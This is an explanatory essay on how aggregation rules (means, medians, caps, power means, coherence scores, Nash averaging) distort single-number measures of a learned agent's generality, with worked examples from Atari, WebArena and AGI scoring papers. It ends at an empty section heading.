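# Why a single score is a poor measure of how general a learned agent is

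## What does a single score claim to say about generality?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include a chess program, a robot that sorts parcels, and a language model that books a flight through a web browser. A learned agent acquired its behaviour through training or simulated evolution, rather than from rules a programmer wrote case by case. Researchers usually test such agents on many tasks, combine the results into one number and rank the agents by it. People then tend to treat the number as a measure of how general an agent is. Whether they are right to do so depends on how the number is produced.

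*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as a pair: an environment, and a function that turns the record of what an agent did there into a score. A score matrix is a table of these scores with one row per agent and one column per task. Raw scores rarely share a unit, since one game awards thousands of points and another ends in a win or a loss. A normalised score therefore rescales each raw score against reference points, often random play and human play. If random play earns 200 points in some game and a practised human earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points is halfway between them, so its normalised score is 50 out of 100.

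An aggregation rule then turns each row of the matrix into a single number or a ranking. The plain average is the most familiar one. Take two invented agents, N (for narrow) and B (for broad), and four tasks scored from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

N has the higher mean. Any such mean depends on a task distribution, which is the set of tasks an agent might face together with the weight or probability of each. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) expresses the score on a set of tests as the expected result on a task drawn at random from the distribution attached to that set. A plain average over four tasks is the special case in which each task has a weight of one quarter.

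A mean score blends capability and generality. Capability is how difficult a task an agent can do. Generality is how widely and evenly its competence extends over different tasks, including tasks nobody prepared it for. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was extremely capable at chess but had almost no generality. Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Barack and Jaegle (2022) make a similar contrast in *Extended Intelligence*, using two characters from Crosby and Shevlin: a Fragile Genius, who is brilliant under a narrow set of conditions and brittle outside them, and a Resilient Expert, who does reasonably well on a range of moderately difficult tasks. N resembles the Genius and B the Expert, but the likeness is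 limited, because B's four scores of 70 show evenness only across those four tasks and give no information about a fifth task of a kind B has never met.

### Three uses of one number

People use a score to describe an agent, to rank agents against each other, and to choose which agent to keep or train further. A score of 75 describes N badly, because N doesn't score near 75 on any task, and an agent with 75 on every task would get the same score. The mean ranks N above B, which is defensible if the four tasks matter equally and a surplus on one can make up for a failure on another. A developer who keeps only the top scorer discards B, the only one of the two agents with any competence at task 4. Chojecki's paper is a theoretical sketch without data, but it hardly needs data to describe many training methods, from reinforcement learning (learning from reward) to self-play, as an ascent on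 some measure of capability. On this description, the choice of measure shapes the agent that training produces.

There are still good reasons to want a single number. N is better than B on three tasks and worse on one, so the four results alone don't rank them. A team that wants to know whether this year's agent improves on last year's needs a common scale. Legg and Hutter open their conclusion with a plea from the researcher W. L. Johnson for a relative measure of intelligence, so that the field could tell whether it was making progress. They also reject the scale that IQ tests use, which places a person relative to a population. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with the technology, so they want an absolute value that doesn't change when new agents arrive. A single number also lets an automated procedure rank thousands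 of candidate agents overnight, when nobody can weigh each agent's results. Even Chojecki, who prefers a list of scores, one for each family of abilities, allows anyone who needs a single figure to combine them.

### Universal intelligence

The purest attempt at a single number is Legg and Hutter's own. They went through dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and took the common core to be the ability to reach goals in many different environments. They then turned this into a formula:

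$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is any one of them. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. V is the total reward the agent collects in that environment, averaged over chance events. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in Υ.

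The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A certain polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would count 58 as wrong. Legg and Hutter's weighting is meant to ensure that agents that reason in the simple way do well on average. They distinguish complexity from difficulty, since an environment with intricate behaviour is still very easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

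Two invented environments show how much the weights can affect which agent ranks higher. In Lamp, the agent has two buttons and earns reward for pressing the left one. In Warehouse, it has to route goods through a building whose layout keeps changing. Suppose the shortest program for Lamp takes 4 bits and the one for Warehouse takes 10. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the 6-bit difference matters for the comparison.) The universal weights are then 1/16 for Lamp and 1/1,024 for Warehouse, a ratio of 64 to 1. Agent P scores 0.50 in Lamp and 0 in Warehouse, while agent Q scores 0.45 in Lamp and a perfect 1 in Warehouse. With equal weights, Q would win with an average of 0.725 to P's 0.25. With the universal weights, P gets 0.50/16, or 0.0313, and Q gets 0.45/16 + 1/1,024, or 0.0291. P therefore counts as more intelligent, because any lead in Lamp above 1/64 outweighs a perfect score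 in Warehouse.

The full sum runs over infinitely many environments, and an agent able to run a warehouse would probably pick up many simple regularities that P misses. The measure gives sensible results for some familiar cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue does nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter place it below a toy learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It maximises expected reward over all these environments at once, and no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter leave open whether a person would score far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain handles input from the human senses.

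Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score, because no procedure finds the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the score as a definition and suggest that a practical test could sample environment programs and weight the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the definition's major drawback is that it does not suit the direct evaluation of real agents.

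### Objections to the weights

The steep preference for simplicity drew criticism early on. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points to the very high weight that the simplest problems receive. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) had already made a more specific objection. Its version of the formula also weights the rewards within an environment, and the early ones may weigh most, so lucky actions in the first steps of a simple environment can add more to an agent's score than good actions in a very difficult one.

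Lamp illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the first step carries half of the time weight. An agent with an arbitrary built-in habit of pressing left first gains 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 from that press. Flawless work in Warehouse adds at most 1/1,024, which is thirty-two times less. Averaging over chance does not remove this kind of luck, because the habit is a fixed part of the agent. A mirror-image Lamp, in which the right button is rewarded, would offset the gain only if the two Lamps have programs of nearly equal length, which depends on the reference machine.

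Hibbard also questions the appeal to Occam's razor, which favours short programs as explanations. This measure instead uses programs as environments to test the agent, and longer programs arguably set harder tests. He acknowledges, however, that one cannot simply reverse the weights. There are infinitely many environments and the weights must have a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

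The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter simply picked one in their 2006 paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. Hibbard proves that this choice can almost entirely determine an agent's score. For any given environment, he constructs a universal machine on which that environment has a one-bit program, and so a weight of 1/2. The other programs all begin with a long run of zeros, which makes the combined weight of all other environments as small as he likes. An agent's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its result in the favoured environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They suggest allowing only simple machines, and expect that switching between these would matter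 little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that no elegant solution exists. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes the choice as "highly nontrivial".

Giving all environments equal weight does not help either. Hibbard examines a finite version of the measure in which all environments with the same number of internal states have the same weight and no environment ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The past behaviour of these environments, taken together, gives no information about their future behaviour, so agents have nothing to learn from experience. A useful score therefore has to give more weight to environments with some pattern in them.

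### A score belongs to a set of tasks

A benchmark of four tasks, or four hundred, is biased in the same way. Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They conclude that a test suite, which its designers present as a model of generality, defines just another specific task, getting the highest aggregate result on that suite. In their example, which is close to N and B, one agent scores 1.0 and 0 on two equally weighted tests and another scores 0.5 on both. Anyone who believes in a single scale has to call the two agents equally intelligent. They also hold that intelligence is incommensurable across agents and contexts, but the point about suites doesn't support so strong a claim. Results on one specific task may still predict results on others. Barack and Jaegle accept that such a connection can be found empirically, though they deny that it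 is ever necessary.

Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a list of conditions, including breadth and robustness, each stated relative to a task distribution. He then proves that an agent can meet the conditions under one distribution and fail them under another. The proof takes a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, sets the pass mark between the two scores, and puts all the weight first on the good task and then on the bad one. Nobody would test generality with a one-task distribution, so the theorem shows that the result logically depends on the distribution but gives little indication of how much sensible distributions disagree.

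Ordinary weights can reverse the ranking of the two invented agents. If task 4 has weight w and the other three tasks share the rest, N's weighted mean is 100 × (1 − w), while B's is 70 for any w. N leads at w = 0.25, the two tie at w = 0.3, and B leads above that. A designer might give task 4 a third of the weight because users meet it more often, which would put B ahead on the same results.

Majumdar also overstates his theorem when he claims that arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, his proof requires moving more than 5% of the weight onto a task the agent fails.

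One might try to avoid choosing a distribution by demanding a good result under all of them. The least favourable distribution puts all its weight on the agent's worst task, so the demand comes down to reading off the lowest score, which is 0 for N and 70 for B. Majumdar rejects such worst-case standards because a single hostile task, added to the set, can sink any agent. (Milder penalties for low results, such as power means, can lie between the plain average and this minimum.)

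A defender of single scores can accept nearly all of this and reply that a distribution may still be right for a stated purpose. For example, a company that wants an agent for its help desk can count how often each kind of request arrives and use the counts as weights. The critics allow for this. Barack and Jaegle advise researchers who want to know how an agent would do in a human-like environment to make the suite as close as possible to the tasks and contexts that matter to people. Hibbard proposes environments written as ordinary numerical programs, arguing that they resemble the physical world. Another proposal, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, would let evolving populations of agents supply the environments.

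The reply is strong where the purpose is definite. Suppose task 4 makes up a tenth of the help desk's work. The weighted mean is then 90 for N and 70 for B, and N may well be the better choice if staff can handle the tenth of requests that N gets wrong. That 90 applies only to N at that help desk, and a company with a different mix of requests would have to work out its own figure. The reply is weaker for generality, which includes tasks nobody prepared the agent for, because no company can count requests it has not foreseen.

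## How can a narrow agent get the higher average?

N has a higher average than B, 75 to 70, although it fails task 4 completely. This is possible because a high score on one task offsets a low score on another when they are averaged. N leads B by 30 points on each of three tasks, 90 points in all, and trails by 70 on the fourth. Its net lead is 20 points, which averages to 5 points over the four tasks.

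Adding tasks can make such a failure easier to offset, and so easier to overlook. If an agent scores 0 on one of four tasks, it needs a lead of a little over 23 points on each of the other three to overtake B (70/3). On a suite of 57 tasks, it needs a lead of only slightly more than 1.25 points on each of the other 56 (70/56). An agent that fails on a quarter of the tasks still needs a lead of a little over 23 points on the rest, however many tasks there are, so enlarging a benchmark doesn't hide a broad weakness.

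### How often a task counts

Counting task 4 twice gives it a weight of 0.4, past the 0.3 at which N and B tie, and N's mean falls to 60. The same thing happens by accident when a suite contains two near-copies of a test. (Nash averaging, one proposed remedy, computes the weights so that copies add nothing.)

Tests of language-model agents often weight each category by the number of tasks it happens to contain. In their survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the Overall Score, a weighted average of the success rates in each category, as the most widely adopted aggregate measure of generality. They take a high Overall Score as a sign of consistent performance, but also warn that it can hide large gaps. Their example is an agent that succeeded on 43.1% of tasks overall and 61.3% of forum tasks, but on only 14.6% in a category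 that makes up 5.91% of the data and so has little effect on the total.

The survey mislabels that category as content management and describes the 5.91% as a share of the training data. The figures come from *AgentOccam* (2024), which tests a web agent of that name, built on GPT-4 Turbo, on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites. There the 14.6% belongs to tasks that span several sites, 48 of the 812 test tasks. On content management the agent reached 45.6%. The argument survives the correction, and the same table strengthens it with results for two older agents that the researchers ran again (success rates in per cent):

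| Agent | All 812 tasks | Forum (106 tasks) | Multi-site (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's own agent | 16.5 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| SteP | 33.3 | 52.8 | 12.5 |
| AgentOccam | 43.1 | 61.3 | 14.6 |

The last column amounts to 8, 6 and 7 solved tasks, too few to rank the three agents on multi-site work. Still, the overall rate rose from 16.5% to 43.1% with no sign of progress on those tasks. If AgentOccam had failed all 48 of them, its overall rate would have dropped by less than one point. Weighting the six categories equally doesn't reveal the weakness either, since it lowers AgentOccam's score only from 43.1% to 41.1%. The number of multi-site tasks is also a poor guide to how much multi-site work matters. WebArena's designers produced the 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates with different keywords, so a category's weight depends on how many templates and variants they wrote.

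### Scores with no upper limit

Every result so far has been between 0 and 100. When results have no upper limit, one task can outweigh all the others, as happened with the Atari suite. In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play Atari 2600 games. They offered it as a test of general competence because the games were varied and independent companies had made them, which kept out the experimenters' bias. Researchers settled on a set of 57 games.

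Raw points were useless for an average. As Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, notes, scores in Pong run from −21 to 21 and those in Chopper Command from 0 to 999,900. One per cent of Chopper Command's range is more than 200 times the whole range of Pong. Researchers therefore adopted the human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}$$

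The human reference player scores 100%, but the scale has no upper limit. Suppose an agent scores 10,000% on one game and 0%, the level of random play, on the other 56. Its mean is 10,000/57, or about 175%. An agent that matches the human on all 57 games has a mean of 100%.

Real agents showed a milder form of the same problem. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first agent to beat the human reference on every one of the 57 games, and compared it with earlier agents. Apart from the count of games, the figures are percentages of the human reference:

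| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean with each game capped at 100 | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662 | 2,382 | 89.9 | 51 |
| Agent57 | 4,766 | 1,933 | 100.0 | 57 |
| R2D2 | 4,622 | 1,936 | 94.3 | 52 |
| NGU | 3,422 | 1,360 | 95.1 | 51 |

MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, leads on both the mean and the median. Its score of 27,469% on Beam Rider contributes 482 percentage points to the mean, but it plays at random level on Venture.

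The closer the human reference is to the best possible score, the less a game can add to the mean. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so no agent can get more than 108%. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human there. Going from random play to a perfect run adds 1.9 points to the mean, about 1/250 of what MuZero gains from Beam Rider.

### Medians, caps and the interquartile mean

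Many researchers turned to the median, the 29th of the 57 results in order of size, because one very high score can't move it. The median sometimes ranks two agents in the opposite order from the mean. Agent57 leads R2D2 by 4,766 to 4,622 on the mean but trails it by about two points on the median, although the paper's text says it leads on both. Fan describes a starker case, in which Go-Explore, an agent built for games where rewards are hard to find, has a higher mean than Agent57 but fails at several other games, including Breakout and Boxing.

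The median reduces the influence of outliers, but it also ignores failures. N's median is 100 and B's is 70. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that an agent can score zero on nearly half of the tasks, or up to 28 Atari games, without changing its median. Fan adds that developers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games where its scores are near the middle of its range.

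Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues preferred a cap, which counts results above 100% as 100% and results below 0 as 0. MuZero then drops from first place to last, behind even NGU, which has the lowest uncapped mean in the table. Both agents beat the human on 51 games, so the difference comes from how badly they do on the other six. Below the cap, high scores on some tasks still make up for low scores on others. With a cap at 100, N leads B by 75 to 70. With a cap at 70, N gets 52.5 and B keeps its 70, so the ranking depends on where the cap is set.

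That level was in dispute. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the average human player with human world records, and by that standard agents were far from solving most of the games. Fan completed the list of records in 2021 and counted at least 35 that no leading agent had broken. Changing the reference also changes rankings. MuZero has a much higher median than GDI, a method Fan helped to develop, when scores are compared with the average player's, but a lower median when they are compared with the records. Fan argues for the records, which may well be the better reference, but that choice favours GDI.

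Agarwal and colleagues were mainly worried about chance. Training involves randomness, so the same algorithm scores differently each time, and researchers usually report only 3 to 10 runs per game. The team ran five algorithms 100 times each on a 26-game version of the suite and found that it took about 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement using the median. Outliers distort the mean. Two agents scored above 5,000% on the game James Bond, which adds more than 90 points to a mean over 55 games. Their alternative, the interquartile mean, pools all runs of all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It resists outliers and varies less from one set of runs to the next than the median does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still uses it, for tests on modified Atari games. The study first averages the variants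 of each game, so that a game with many variants doesn't get extra weight.

A more reliable number is not necessarily a better measure of generality. The interquartile mean discards the 0 and one of the 100s from N's four results, which leaves 100 against B's 70 and widens N's lead from 5 points to 30. It would also discard the six games on which MuZero fell short of the human. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also reporting the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target such as human level. The order of the algorithms changed again on this measure. Recent ones had gained on average but seemed to do worse on the games where agents remained below human level.

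Several kinds of test have replaced the 57 Atari games, but none has the standing Atari once had. Reinforcement-learning researchers use altered Atari games and Procgen, a set of 16 games designed to test generalisation. For language-model agents, Zhang and colleagues list WebArena and other web benchmarks, household simulators, and OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop programs. They also complain that the field has no standard way to state how general an agent is claimed to be. Many of the newer tasks are scored only as success or failure. This rules out a score of 27,469%, but success on some tasks can still offset failure on others, and the average still depends on how the tasks are weighted.

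### Gains measured against a baseline

The choice of formula can make scores open-ended again. Papers on Procgen often reported results as ratios to those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games with very high ratios then largely determined the mean, and recommended rescaling scores between each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

Measuring improvement as a ratio magnifies gains that start from a low base. Going from 0.05 to 0.5 is a 900% improvement, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 is a 12.5% improvement, so an average with equal weights counts the first gain 72 times as much as the second. But if the numbers are success rates, the second gain removes a larger share of failures. It cuts the failure rate by 50%, from 20% to 10%, while the first cuts it by 47%, from 95% to 50%.

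Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, use a ratio of this kind. Their benchmark gives coding agents seven machine-learning tasks, a single graphics card and 40 to 120 minutes per task. For each task the agent starts from a working program, the baseline, and tries to train a better model. With s for the agent's average result over five runs and b for the baseline's result, the gain is

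$$\frac{s-b}{b}\ \text{ if higher is better,}\qquad \frac{b-s}{b}\ \text{ if lower is better,}$$

and the aggregate score is the mean of the seven gains. Two of the agents compare as follows:

| Task | Baseline | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT 5.5 | Gain, Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.233 | 2.096 | +35.1% | +39.0% |
| Image classification | 0.343 | 0.681 | 0.664 | +98.6% | +93.5% |
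| Image segmentation | 0.660 | 0.832 | 0.786 | +26.1% | +19.0% |
| Graph learning | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.778 | +8.5% | +10.2% |
| Tabular prediction | 0.806 | 0.963 | 0.972 | +19.5% | +20.6% |
| Time-series forecasting (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.381 | 0.380 | +0.8% | +1.0% |
| Text classification | 0.793 | 0.921 | 0.932 | +16.2% | +17.5% |
| Mean gain | | | | +29.3% | +28.7% |

GPT 5.5 does better on five of the seven tasks but still has the lower aggregate, because image classification dominates the sum. That task supplies nearly half of the total even for the top agent, Opus 4.7, while forecasting supplies about 1%. Image classification counts for so much because its baseline was weak, classifying only 34% of the images correctly after five passes through the training data. If Kampa and colleagues had trained the baseline until it reached 50%, Opus 4.7's gain on that task would have been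 38% instead of 101%, with no change in what the agent did.

Another reasonable formula reverses the order of the two agents in the table. If the gain is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that an agent closes, GPT 5.5 gets 0.433 and Sonnet 4.6 gets 0.431. The lead under each formula is small compared with the variation between runs, so neither means much. Neither agent is a specialist, but the published formula would favor one that was good at image classification and mediocre elsewhere.

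### Losses with no lower limit

An average can also put specialists at a disadvantage. Under Kampa and colleagues' formula, an agent that eliminated all error on either of the two tasks where a lower score is better would gain 100% on that task, but its possible losses are unlimited. A forecasting error ten times the baseline's would count as −900% and lower the aggregate by about 129 points, more than four times the best aggregate in the study. However, the worst forecasting error among the seven agents was only 1.4% above the baseline's.

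N would do badly on a scale with no lower limit. Suppose task 4 deducts points for every mistake and N scores −500 instead of 0, with its other three results still perfect. Its mean is then −50, and B wins by 120 points. Evolutionary computing has the same problem when it selects candidates by the sum of their errors, and lexicase selection avoids it by comparing them on one test at a time. Whether an average favours N or B therefore depends partly on the scoring scale. Having no upper limit, as in Atari, helps an agent with a few enormous successes, while having no lower limit helps one that never fails badly.

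## Does a different averaging rule solve the problem?

Rules that resist outliers, such as the median and the interquartile mean, ignore N's failure on task 4. To penalise failure, a rule has to do the opposite and let the lowest results count for more than the others. The power mean does this to an adjustable degree. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

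A power mean with exponent p = 1 is the arithmetic mean, the plain average used so far. As p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

| Rule | N (100, 100, 100, 0) | B (70, 70, 70, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 70 |
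| Interquartile mean | 100 | 70 |
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 75 | 70 |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 56 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 |

N and B tie at an exponent of about 0.81, so lowering the exponent modestly from 1, the plain average, puts B ahead. At an exponent of 0 or below, a single result of zero makes the whole score zero.

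The exponent determines how much a low score on one task reduces the average. To match B, N would need 24 points on task 4 under the geometric mean, 37 under the harmonic mean and 70 under the minimum. The definition of generality doesn't determine which exponent is right.

The geometric mean has a practical advantage over the arithmetic mean, because its rankings don't depend on the units used to score each task. If a tester scored task 4 from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, B's arithmetic mean would rise from 70 to 87.5 while N's stayed at 75, and B would overtake N. Under the geometric mean, doubling all scores on one task multiplies every agent's result by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

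All these rules still depend on how the tester groups the tasks. If the tester merges tasks 3 and 4 into one category and scores it by its plain average, N's scores become 100, 100 and 50. Their geometric mean is 79, which puts N ahead of B again. Splitting a category can lower the score instead, because if the tester divides it finely enough, the agent will usually fail some part completely, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

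### A coherence score for AGI

The choice of mean makes a large difference to one prominent score. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence. They divided cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, on which most modern IQ tests draw. Each domain gets a score from 0 to 100, and the arithmetic mean of the ten is the AGI score. They published results for two OpenAI language models:

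| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Mean | 27 | 58 |

(GPT-5's 50 for working memory is the value that produces the reported mean. Its listed subtests add up to only 40, which would make the mean 57.)

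Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the mean allows exceptional skill in some domains to make up for the complete absence of another. The proposed alternative computes the power mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for area under the curve. An agent with equal scores in all domains has a flat curve and keeps its arithmetic mean, while an uneven agent loses height as the exponent falls. The published results, in per cent, are:

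| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

On this measure B keeps its 70 and N drops to about 25. The penalty is severe because a zero in any domain removes nearly all of the curve below p = 0, which is half of its width. An agent with 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth would get 38, less than an agent with 40 in all ten. That ranking would be easier to defend if the missing ability were reasoning than if it were hearing.

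The size of the penalty also depends on a technical constant. A true zero would make the geometric mean exactly 0 and the harmonic mean undefined, so Fourati replaces any score below one millionth with one millionth. GPT-5's only zero is in memory storage. With the domain scores written as fractions, the product of the other nine is 0.00907. Multiplying by the floor and taking the tenth root gives

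$$(0.00907 \times 0.000001)^{1/10} \approx 0.157$$

The reported 16% rises to 39% with a floor of 1%, which is a reasonable guess at the smallest competence a test could detect. The same change raises the AUC from 24% to about 36% for GPT-5 and from 7% to about 12% for GPT-4. The result also depends on the units. Fourati's formula is written for scores from 0 to 100, but the reported 16% requires scores from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 100 scale, a floor of one millionth of a point gives about 10%. GPT-5 stays well ahead of GPT-4 in every version, so the measure ranks these two models reliably but doesn't establish how far either is from AGI.

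Fourati defends the strict means by arguing that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, so a failure in one domain can impair the whole system. This is plausible for some pairs of abilities, but if poor memory limits an agent's reasoning, reasoning tests that draw on memory should already show it, and a strict mean then counts the same weakness twice. Whether the penalty is justified depends on how much of the harm the domain scores miss, which Fourati does not measure.

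The paper compares the AUC with results on other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Those scores are closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24% than to its mean of 58%. GPT-4's AUC of 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of language-reasoning problems. These matches are weak evidence, since percentages on different tests have no common scale and a different floor would have changed the AUC.

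Fourati also applied the measure to 17 published benchmark results for four models, covering mathematics, coding, screen reading and other skills. Gemini 3 Pro came first at every exponent, with an AUC of 67% and an arithmetic mean of 72%. It scored only 31% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17 benchmarks, so the close match found for GPT-5 does not recur here. On the published scores, GPT-5.1 ranks second by arithmetic mean (58.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 56.5), but Claude ranks second by geometric mean (42.3 to 39.7). GPT-5.1 scored lowest on a set of contest mathematics problems (1.0% to Claude's 1.6%) and a test of reading computer screens (3.5% to Claude's 36.2%).

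Under the harmonic mean, the mathematics result alone supplies 63% of the sum that determines GPT-5.1's score. A strict mean is therefore also vulnerable to outliers, since one very hard test can outweigh the other sixteen. Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and recommends publishing both the arithmetic mean and the AUC.

### Letting the results choose the weights

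Power means change how scores combine but leave the choice of tasks to the tester. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, tried to automate that choice with Nash averaging, which treats the score matrix as a game between two players. One player picks an agent and wants a high score, and the other picks a task and wants a low one. Both may choose at random with fixed probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own probabilities. Nash averaging uses the task player's equilibrium probabilities as the task weights.

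Take two agents, A and C, and two tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 50 |

If task 1 has weight w and task 2 has weight 1 − w, A's weighted score is 100w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 80w, and C's is 40w + 60(1 − w) = 60 − 20w. The agent player will pick whichever agent scores higher, so the task player wants the higher score to be as low as possible. This happens at w = 0.4, where both agents score 52. The agent player has to mix as well, because the task player could exploit a fixed choice of A by always setting task 2. Choosing A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8 gives an expected score of 52 on either task.

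Now suppose the tester adds a copy of task 2. A's arithmetic mean falls to 46.7 and C's rises to 53.3, which reverses the ranking even though the copy adds no information. In the game, the task player can divide its weight of 0.6 between the two identical tasks, and both agents still get 52. When several equilibria exist, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the most even probabilities, which here gives each copy 0.3.

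A rating method is clone-invariant if adding a copy of a task or an agent leaves existing ratings unchanged. Many common methods lack this property, including Elo, which chess organisations use to estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. Balduzzi and colleagues consider three agents that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, each winning 90% of its games against one opponent and losing 90% against the other. All three have an Elo rating of 0. Adding a second copy of the third agent lowers the first agent's rating to −63 and raises the second's to 63, though no agent plays differently. With a clone-invariant method, a tester can add every available task without first removing duplicates.

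Nash averaging's clone invariance prevents N from gaining from a suite full of the tasks it does best, but it doesn't make the method rank B higher for performing evenly across tasks. In the game between N and B, any weight of 0.3 or more on task 4 is an equilibrium for the task player. The most even of these distributions puts exactly 0.3 on task 4, and at that weight N and B tie at 70.

The method regularly produces ties at the top, and these can hide progress. If A improves on task 2 from 20 to 50, the equilibrium weight on task 1 falls to 1/7, and A and C both get 57.1. They are still tied, and C's rating has risen by five points even though C has not changed.

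Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 Atari players, including a human and a random player, on 54 games. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Under the plain average, the human scored 0.470 and the leader 0.755. Under Nash averaging, the human tied for first place with four agents at 0.354. The researchers concluded that the 54 games included too many that suited current agents and too few that tested specifically human skills. But five games carried all the weight, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. An opponent looking for the agents' weaknesses had chosen those five.

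Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) made this concentration their main objection to Nash averaging in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. With eight Atari agents, Nash averaging gave weight to only four of the 54 games. When they added a human and a random player, it again gave weight to four, but only Breakout was in both sets. They found the same pattern on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models that includes database work, puzzles and web shopping. Web shopping received 86.5% of the weight and household tasks the rest. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and Nash averaging ranked GPT-4 equal with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

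Clone invariance also has a drawback. A company that cares twice as much about task 2 might enter it twice, but the method is designed to ignore the copy. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with the weights. They also warn that it is only as good as the agents and tasks supplied to it.

### A game about differences between agents

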